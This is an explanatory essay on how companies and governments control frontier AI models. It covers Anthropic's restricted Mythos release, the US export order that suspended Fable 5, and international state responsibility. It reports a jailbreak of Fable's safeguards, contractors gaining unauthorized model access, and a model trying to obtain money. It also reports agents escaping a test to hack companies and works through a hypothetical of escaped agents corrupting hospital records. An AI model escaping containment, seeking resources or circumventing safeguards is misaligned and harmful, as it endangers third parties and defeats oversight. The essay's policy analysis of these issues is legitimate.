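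Anthropic later had another of its models search everything the contractors had typed. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from people testing the safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap therefore probably did no harm, but Anthropic concluded that similar failures it didn't know about were now more likely. Its February risk report, published while the filters were still off, did not cover these platforms.

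Congress can question AI companies after an incident. Representative Greg Casar demanded details in August 2026 after Anthropic disclosed three security incidents involving its models. He later wrote again to complain that Anthropic had not fully explained which models and what period its review of 141,006 test runs covered, or how one of its models had tried to obtain money.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

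On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. This ability can be used either to repair software or to break into it. Anthropic decided against a public release and created Project Glasswing, which gave access to the model to organisations that would use it to fix their own systems before attackers had a comparable model.

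Anthropic itself chose the project's eleven launch partners, including Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It put up to $100 million in usage credits into the project. It later explained that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic briefed federal officials before the launch, and the National Security Agency got access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026).

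The list makes sense if the goal is to fix a lot of the world's software quickly. It also gave a head start to some very large companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which offered the model on their clouds. Two weeks later, OpenAI made a different choice about who should have this kind of power and offered a less capable cybersecurity model to thousands of vetted defenders.

Some experts thought Anthropic was exaggerating. The security writer Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play", though he also thought the people worried about its implications were right. Stanislav Fort, the founder of a security company, showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the bugs Anthropic had publicised. Detecting a known bug is much easier than finding thousands of new ones. Still, if small models can do part of the work, keeping Mythos from the public protects people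 less than it seems to.

Despite the restrictions, a small group in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos on the day of the announcement. In August Anthropic described an incident that may have been the same one. Contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets a program use a model, which gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors never had the weights, so revoking the key was enough to end their access.

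About three weeks after the launch, Anthropic wanted to add roughly 70 organisations, for a total of about 120. The White House told the company it opposed the plan. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* (2026) gives two reasons, both from press reports citing an administration official. One was that more users meant more chances of misuse, and the other was that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organisations without making the model work less well for the government.

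A government acting as a steward might well give the first reason. The second is a customer's complaint, and it shows how far the government depended on a private company's spare capacity. Other agencies also wanted to become customers. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was discussing terms with Anthropic, even though the Pentagon had excluded the company. Departments such as Energy and Treasury could use the model to look for weaknesses in the power grid and the financial system.

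On 2 June Anthropic expanded the project anyway, by about 150 organisations, more than twice the number the White House had opposed. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said it had first worked closely with its partners and the US government for several weeks, but it did not say whether the White House had dropped its objection. The government had gained some delay and a place in the discussion, but not a veto, at least until it turned to an export order later that month.

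Foreign governments had less to bargain with. All eleven launch partners were American. The organisations that joined in June came from more than 15 countries, and some of them maintain software that governments around the world use, so those governments may benefit indirectly. A foreign government that wanted Mythos for its own networks would have to persuade Anthropic, which also had to consider possible objections from the US government. Britain was better placed than most because its institute already tested Anthropic's models.

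### Where custody ends

A company has this control only while the weights stay on machines it can access. Once it publishes the weights, it loses custody of them. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is one of the leading open-weight models. Anyone who has downloaded it can run it without an account, and Z.ai can't see their prompts, refuse their requests or cut off their access. Z.ai can remove the file from its website and publish a safer version, but the old copies will still work.

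This is why open-weight models attract many users. A hospital in Brazil that runs one on its own computers does not have to worry that an American company will change its rules, or that the White House will object to the hospital's place on a list.

A restricted release may gain only a few months. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and warned that they could release them without safeguards. The best Chinese models are still some months behind, so the ai.rud.is blogger probably goes too far in considering GLM-5.3 as capable as Mythos 5, which would make the restrictions on Mythos look rather pointless.

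The delay still has some value. By June the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. But people still had to verify, report and repair them, which now took longer than finding them. An attacker with an open-weight model can exploit any flaws that remain.

A company also loses all custody of a model if someone steals its weights. Anthropic expects theft to become more tempting as it checks customers more strictly and blocks more kinds of misuse, because these measures make it harder to get access to a powerful model legitimately.

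Rivals can also get much of the benefit of a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer collects many of a model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. In April the White House accused Chinese companies of distilling American companies' models on an industrial scale. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 transcripts and they make the imitating model measurably better at risky tasks. Anthropic now shortens and rewrites some of the reasoning its models show users to make it less useful to copy, but says these defences are not yet highly robust.

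Knowledge of how to build the models is even harder to guard. It is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), an employee can give some of it away in a brief conversation.

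## How a government can control a model it does not own

In the spring of 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to let more organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, but Anthropic went ahead on 2 June. Ten days later the Commerce Department sent the company a letter about its newest models, and within hours Anthropic had switched them off for every customer. The government did not own the models, and no federal law required an AI company to get approval before releasing a model.

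### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model for selected partners. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the administration about this, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

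Officials first asked Anthropic to hold the model back, though accounts of the request conflict. Axios' *Scoop* quoted an administration official who said the government had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic said that officials gave no details in their first call and wanted Fable taken down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. In every account, the government asked for a withdrawal and Fable stayed on sale.

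A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required Anthropic to get a licence before it gave any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

Americans could legally keep using both models, but Anthropic cut off everyone. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An account with an Ohio address might belong to a student from Brazil, and serving that student would have broken the order. Reddie suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose, which is possible because a worldwide outage put more pressure on the government than a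 partial one would have.

Anthropic obeyed the directive and objected to it the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as little more than asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, which had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report, including its own older Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a product, no company could release a frontier model again. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

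The government's reasons came out piecemeal, mostly through unnamed officials. One told Fox Business that Anthropic had responded recklessly and lost the administration's trust. Another told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its defences. Sacks thought the bypass was serious enough to make the model work as a cyber weapon. There was also a report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. However, Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, noted that the report rested on a single source and that Anthropic said officials had never raised it.

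Anthropic probably had the stronger technical argument. It had an obvious interest in finding the flaw trivial, but outsiders could check its claim about other models, and the government published nothing to rebut it. Officials could still have been right that a company shouldn't be the only judge of whether its own product is safe to sell, even if they were wrong about this flaw.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented and let Anthropic resume supplying Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) put the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable remained restricted, even though it had more safeguards than Mythos. This order makes some sense because Anthropic knew who the Mythos users were. Lutnick also kept the right to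 change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). For a few days in June, the commerce secretary therefore had the final say over who could use Anthropic's most dangerous model, a decision Anthropic had made itself in April.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Commerce could bring back the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

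Anthropic said that, as its side of the settlement, it had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless programming work more often. It said it would also give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell officials about serious jailbreaks, set aside computing power for government research, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry.

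### Whether using a model is an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could also serve military purposes. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security normally sets these requirements through published rules. It can act faster by privately sending one company an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for certain transactions from then on. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Those letters covered particular customers, while the one Anthropic received covered every foreign national.

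Lutnick relied on two provisions, described in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation covering items that might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The regulation is an awkward basis for a worldwide ban. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick restricted people of every foreign nationality and did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

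Both provisions also apply only if something is exported. When a customer in Toronto asks Fable a question, a data centre computes the answer and sends back text, but the customer never receives the weights. Commerce had concluded in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies had relied on those opinions for years, and the bureau still had them on its website when Lutnick wrote his letter.

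In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce regulate remote access to controlled items (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The sponsors of the Senate version had said that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access (Office of Senator McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). Several lawyers read the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. The bill also had a different main target. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* describes it as a way to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips they are not allowed to buy.

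A separate rule on "deemed exports" covers foreigners inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a Canadian in Ohio, the law treats this as an export to Canada. The dispute is over what counts as a release. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who chats with Fable learns nothing about its weights or code, so calling this a release is a considerable stretch, according to the Harvard essay.

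Commerce could answer that access does reveal the technology gradually, because rivals can train their own models on a model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this. The Harvard essay replies with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code that hardly anyone can read. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. If that laborious route does not count as a release, it is hard to see why distillation should.

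The legal theory is stronger if the controlled item is a model's answer rather than the model itself. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that working attack code might count as information necessary to develop a controlled cyber weapon, and the user clearly receives that code. But this would justify controlling only the dangerous answers, and Lutnick controlled both models outright. To defend that, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

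Rozenshtein thinks export law fits the weights best. A control on the weights alone would not have affected ordinary customers. It would have applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires before Commerce identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not need one (S&P Global, 2026).

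Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the case is now less likely to produce a ruling on whether access is an export.

The order worked even though its legal basis was doubtful. Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it disobeyed, and a court challenge could have taken months. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that the risk of another shutdown would have threatened the sale. A government can therefore use a doubtful legal argument to stop a model, at least when the company has a lot to lose and wants to stay on good terms with the government.

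### Voluntary testing, purchasing and the Defense Production Act

President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that seemed to take the opposite approach. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for AI developers. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can choose those partners together with officials. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. The lobbying firm BGR reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that a May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

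The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models, but it leaves every agency's existing powers unchanged. The Commerce Department could therefore use export law to impose licensing on one company, even though the President had declined to require it across the industry.

Other companies took note. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, after sharing the partners' names with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process wasn't quite what the company considered optimal. When a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next developer cooperate, he answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. The framework is legally voluntary, but companies that refuse to cooperate face that threat.

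Leading AI executives signed an accord on model safety with Trump on 29 September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). At its first meeting, the Force commissioned a report on AI's risks and assigned an official to set up incident reporting (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). The Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

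The government can also attach conditions to what it buys. The Pentagon tried this with Anthropic and, when the company kept its limits on military use, designated it a supply-chain risk. A customer that stops buying may hurt the supplier, but it also loses the product. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports from early June that the National Security Agency, part of the same department that had blacklisted Anthropic, was using the company's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

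The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, goes further than a contract. It lets the President make companies accept orders for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Act that required AI developers to report safety test results and the location of large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Cairo Review predicts that officials will consider such powers again if a leading company refuses certain uses. The Act suits cases where the government wants more of a product sooner, such as steel or vaccines. It is much less clear that the Act could make a company remove a safeguard or train a different model, since the government would be ordering a product the company does not make.

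### Three bills in Congress

Anthropic had called for a process set out in law, and some members of Congress also disliked governing by private letter. At Kessler's July hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials increasingly made major policy in letters to single companies rather than in open rules for everyone, according to S&P Global. Kessler doubted that more regulation would improve national security. By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for a more regular process, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

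The FRONTIER Act is the mildest. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the original version in July. Its requirements, including risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, scaled with the size of the developer, and it would have set one national standard to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revision in November replaced that standard with a federal minimum, but it contains no binding federal safety standards. The revision also added catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

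Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues regard this as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. But a formal rule would make a large difference to developers, who would know the test in advance and could appeal to the law if they passed and officials still refused approval.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft whose backers include one Republican. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, a long time in an industry where Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 in two months.

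Companies that accept a government veto in principle may still resist a strong one. Days before the June letter, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessment found unacceptably risky. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were.

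### China and the European Union

China can put far more pressure on its companies than the United States can, so it has less need to seize them. The Cairo Review calls China's approach "state steering". Chinese officials have many ways to influence a company, including cybersecurity reviews, model registration, public contracts, access to computing power and informal guidance.

Some of these controls amount to a licence. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can therefore keep a chatbot off the market. The rules mainly target politically unacceptable content, so approval is not evidence that a model is safe in the way Lutnick was worried about.

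The Chinese state also has people inside companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and one of China's large AI developers, and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. Communist Party rules call for a party branch wherever a company employs at least three party members. A branch gives the party a source of information and a way to pass on its wishes without a public order, even if it does not run the business.

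The Chinese government has also tried to stop AI staff from revealing what they know, which data-centre security cannot prevent. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might give away confidential information.

These powers have limits. The Cairo Review argues that compulsion does not produce good models, and that a lab that lost its best engineers because of bureaucracy could fall behind even with all the computing power the state could give it. China's leading companies also publish the weights of many of their models. This leaves Beijing with less control over some of their best products, even though it has more control over the companies than Washington has over American ones. Beijing could order Z.ai to publish nothing more, but it couldn't recall the copies of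 GLM-5.3 on computers abroad.

The European Union regulates models that are mostly developed elsewhere. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents and carry out its own evaluation. If the risk is serious enough, the Commission can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's timetable gave the Commission these powers from August 2026.

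On paper, this is a clearer power to stop a model than anything in American federal law. But it covers only the European market, so an order to Anthropic to withdraw Fable would not affect customers in Texas. The Commission also can't make a company offer its model in Europe, or keep it running there when another government wants it shut off. Europeans lost Fable this way on 12 June, through an American decision in which they had no part, and some of their lawmakers began to talk about Washington's "kill switch".

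### Stopping, judging and running a model

A state can take the power to shut down a model it doesn't own more easily than any other part of custody. It needs jurisdiction over the company and a penalty the company fears, but not the model's weights, because the company does the switching off. The main weakness of this power is that it depends on the company's control of the model. Lutnick's letter worked because Anthropic still controlled all access to the model, but a similar letter about an open-weight model would have left existing copies running.

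A state can also take over some decisions about how a model is used. For a few days the commerce secretary controlled which organisations could have Mythos 5, and Fable came back with a filter that Anthropic had built to satisfy the government. The order let officials restrict what the models did and for whom, without changing who held the weights. Officials could not use it to make Anthropic serve a customer it had rejected or perform a task it had ruled out, which the Pentagon had failed to achieve through its contracts.

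Judging a model is harder than stopping it. Hoefer distinguishes two tests a government might apply. Under the first, it acts only if a model gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere. Under the second, it acts whenever a model has a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's defence in June relied on the first test, which is fairer to companies and their customers. But to apply it, officials must know what every other model can do, including the Chinese ones that anyone can download. An agency without that knowledge will drift towards the second test, which is easier to administer and could cover almost any frontier model. There is also a respectable argument for the second test, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread.

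The US government has some of the knowledge it needs. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models before release, and Kessler said that the government makes independent assessments. But the center tests under agreements with the developers, and no published standard links its findings to restrictions. By Anthropic's account, the center's researchers agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, both before and after the repair. If so, the reason for the order was a failure in safeguards that the department's own experts considered strong. The June settlement should improve the government's knowledge, but partly through the use of Anthropic's staff and computers.

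The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar problem in the early nuclear era, when it had legal custody of bombs that military personnel mostly looked after. But the Commission owned the Los Alamos laboratory, so when officers claimed that soldiers could maintain the weapons, the laboratory's director could contradict them. The US government owns no laboratory that builds frontier models, and in June it learned about Fable's flaw from Amazon.

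Running a model is harder still, because it takes the weights, a great deal of computing power, and engineers who can keep the system working and repair its safeguards when someone gets past them. The government can buy all this as a service, but then the supplier sets terms and may run short of capacity, as Anthropic nearly did in the spring. Commerce could have kept Fable and Mythos off for years by refusing licences, but it could not have used an export letter to make Anthropic turn them back on.

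## Who answers under international law for a private company's AI

In June 2026 the US government got a private company to shut down its models within hours. The shutdown does not by itself make the United States answerable to other countries for what such models do.

Suppose an American AI company is testing how well its agents can break into computers. The company designed the test and runs it on its own machines, and no official knows about it. The agents are supposed to stay inside a sealed network, but they get onto the internet and break into the computers of a public hospital in Brno, Czech Republic, where they corrupt patient records. The hospital cancels operations for a week. This scenario is plausible. Slabe's *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test in July 2026 and hacked at least two companies.

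The hospital can try to sue the company under Czech or American law, but international law gives it little direct recourse against the company. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that human rights law places no direct duties on private companies because it developed around the relationship between citizens and the state, and argues that this ignores the power of AI companies. The United Nations has principles on business and human rights, but they are voluntary. The Czech government would therefore want to know whether it has a claim against the United States.

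### When a company's act counts as the state's

By default, a state does not answer under international law for a private company's AI. It answers for its own officials, from the president down to a county sheriff, but a company's acts are not the state's merely because the company is headquartered there. The legal rule that decides when an act counts as a state's is called attribution.

The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, wrote the standard statement of the rules on state responsibility. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them heavily. Under the articles, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaks one of its international obligations. Three of the articles matter most for a private company.

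Under Article 5, a state answers for what a company does when using governmental authority that the state's law has given it, as when a private firm runs a prison. Suppose Congress gave an AI company the legal power to test its rivals' models and ban the dangerous ones. If the company's agents damaged the hospital during one of these official tests, the United States would answer, even if the company had exceeded its instructions. But a company that tests its own product is not using governmental authority, so Article 5 does not apply.

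Article 8 covers anyone who acts "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" a state. To meet the control test, the state must have effective control of the particular operation in which the harm occurs. In 1986 the International Court of Justice rejected Nicaragua's attempt to hold the United States responsible for everything done by the contras, the rebels it supported. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) lists what the court considered insufficient: financing, organising and equipping the rebels, selecting targets, and planning an operation as a whole.

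The Yugoslav war crimes tribunal used a looser test of "overall control" in 1999, but it was deciding which laws of war applied to an individual defendant, and the Commission kept the stricter test for states. Even the looser test requires a state to help plan and supervise operations, not just pay for them. The American government's dealings with AI companies fall well short of either test. Officials buy models, evaluate them and have sometimes decided which customers may have one, but none of this amounts to directing a company's agents during a private experiment.

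The drawback of a strict test is that a government can get hackers to do its work while keeping its distance from them. Chatham House (2026) finds important limits on how far international law can constrain and punish such proxies.

Under Article 11, a state also answers for private conduct that it "acknowledges and adopts" as its own. After students seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and kept it going, and the International Court of Justice held that the occupation had become an act of the Iranian state. The United States would likewise be responsible for the Brno intrusion if the White House announced that it was now an American operation and told the company to continue, though merely praising the agents would not be enough.

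The autonomy of AI agents makes little difference to whether a state is responsible for what they do. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a post about work by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, says that the actions of AI agents are not directly attributable to a state. That is true of the Brno test, but only because a company ran it. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons* points out that if a state's own agency deploys the system, the state is responsible, whether a person or a machine carried out the individual action. The National Security Agency, for example, could not escape responsibility by saying that its AI agents had chosen the hospital themselves.

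### What a host state has to do

A better argument for the Czech government is that the United States should have prevented or stopped the damage. The wrongful act is then the US government's own failure to take reasonable steps, known as a failure of due diligence, so the Czech government doesn't have to show that the company acted for the state.

In the classic case, Corfu Channel, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than forty sailors died. Nobody proved that Albania had laid the mines, but the International Court of Justice held it responsible because it must have known about them and gave no warning. The court said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

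CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a guide from a NATO-linked cyber defence centre in Estonia, collects governments' views on how the duty of due diligence applies to computers. Those that accept the duty mostly agree that it concerns conduct, so a state that makes a reasonable effort and fails has not broken it. They also agree that the duty depends on what the state knew and could do.

Whether the United States has breached its duty in the Brno case then depends on what its government knows at the time. When the agents first get out, it knows nothing. The African Union's position is that control over territory does not by itself prove knowledge, and Canada's covers only harmful activity that is under way or about to happen, so there is probably no breach yet. Once Czech investigators trace the intrusion to the company's servers and call Washington, the United States has to do what it reasonably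 can, which would mean contacting the company, getting the agents stopped and telling the Czechs what it finds. Austria gives the example of a state that refuses to investigate after such a warning about criminal hackers, and considers the refusal a violation.

Stopping the agents should be easy, because the company controls the machines they run on. If someone else had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on rented computers in several countries, the United States could do much less, and its duty would shrink accordingly.

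The harm must also be serious. Denmark excludes inconvenience and minor disruption. The Czech Republic accepts that serious harm need not be physical, and gives attacks on medical facilities as an example. In 2020, a cyberattack on the university hospital in the Czech city of Brno forced doctors to postpone operations.

### Whether the state should have known

Most versions of the duty also cover what a state *should* have known. Just Security sees a gap here, because states usually answer for foreseeable harm and AI agents may act unpredictably. The gap is real, since nobody can predict that an agent will attack a particular hospital in Brno. But it is shrinking, because after the events of July 2026 a government can hardly claim that it never imagined agents escaping from a test. Austria measures a state against an average "good government" and says that the standard may change with new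 technology and assessments of risk.

Governments therefore have an incentive not to examine frontier models before release. A government that does examine them learns more about their dangers, so it has more to answer for if it then does nothing. The phrase "should have known" is meant to remove this incentive, but actual knowledge is much easier to prove.

A broader duty would require a state to regulate dangerous activity before anything goes wrong. Costa Rica, for example, thinks states must take appropriate measures against significant cross-border harm even when it comes from lawful activity. In an old precedent, fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia damaged farms in Washington state, and Canada paid compensation after agreeing to arbitration.

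The International Court of Justice greatly strengthened this idea in July 2025 with its advisory opinion on climate change. According to ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, the court said that a state may be responsible if it fails to pass the laws and regulations needed to limit private companies' emissions. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* finds that private actors appear in several parts of the opinion, including its reading of the Paris Agreement. A court could reason about AI in the same way, but it would have less law and evidence to rely on than in climate cases, where there are treaties, a scientific consensus and a quantity that everyone can measure.

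*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI. It cites the explanatory report to the Council of Europe's AI convention, under which each member should apply its own rules to everyone responsible for an AI system, whether public or private. For a country with an AI company like the one in the example, a reasonable minimum might be rules for containing dangerous tests, a duty to report an escape at once, and an official with the power to order a halt. Luo (2026) suggests working through the companies that supply computing power, because they can identify customers, keep records and restrict access. Luo treats these companies as a means by which a state could meet its own duty, and doesn't claim that international law binds them. This approach would help less in the Brno case if the company owned its data centre.

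Whether due diligence binds states in cyberspace is not settled. CCDCOE thinks it does, and lists Australia, France, Germany, Japan and the Czech Republic among the states that agree. Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada have described it as a voluntary norm, and a UN group of government experts listed it as one. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support a binding rule.

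The Czech Republic and the United States would probably have no court to settle such a dispute. The United States stopped accepting the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice during its dispute with Nicaragua, and it can veto measures in the Security Council. The Czech government says it could respond to a clear violation with countermeasures, meaning acts that would otherwise be unlawful, but a country of eleven million people would think carefully before using them against the United States.

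### Treaties that cover private activity

States have sometimes agreed on a stricter rule for a dangerous industry because they considered the default rule too weak. None of the three treaties below applies to the Brno test, because it involves no spacecraft, chemicals or nuclear material, but each could serve as a model for an AI treaty.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 goes furthest in making states answer for private companies. During the negotiations, the Soviet Union wanted only states to operate in space, while the United States wanted to allow companies as well. Article VI was the compromise. It allows companies to operate in space, but states "shall bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. Private activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state.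 A separate article makes a state that launches an object, or has it launched, liable for damage the object does to another party to the treaty.

Völkerrechtsblog's *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* compares two readings of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. The traditional reading treats private space activity much like government activity when assigning responsibility, and the post says this fits what states do. The post argues that the rival reading leads to similar outcomes but would shape space law differently.

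Under an AI treaty with the traditional rule, the test would count as an American act from the start, so the Czech government would not have to prove what the US government knew, or when. It would still have to show that the damage broke an international obligation, and the United States might argue that nobody meant to hit a hospital. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) argues that this kind of defence is becoming less effective. It is difficult, and sometimes impossible, to establish an intention behind what an opaque system does, so the law on the use of force is moving further towards judging states by effects.

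The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, works mainly through inspection. Each member must prohibit "natural and legal persons anywhere on its territory" from doing what the treaty forbids states to do. It must also declare many private plants that handle dangerous chemicals and open them to international inspectors. Phosgene, a gas that armies used in the First World War, is now used to make plastics, and a factory that produces more than 200 tonnes of it a year can be inspected on five days' notice. An American company may insist on a search warrant, but the United States still has a duty to the other members to let the inspection take place.

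Under a similar treaty for AI, the United States would be in breach if it had failed to prohibit uncontained tests, left the company's laboratory off its declaration or turned inspectors away. If it had met its obligations and the agents escaped anyway, it probably would not be responsible for the harm to the hospital. But inspectors might have noticed the weak containment before the escape, which would have helped the patients in Brno more than compensation afterwards.

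Safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty resemble accounting. States without nuclear weapons must accept them on nuclear material in "all peaceful nuclear activities within the territory of such State". Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the records and measure the material to make sure none is missing. They do this regardless of who owns the material, and inspect both fuel owned by private electricity companies in Japan and fuel in Germany owned by Euratom.

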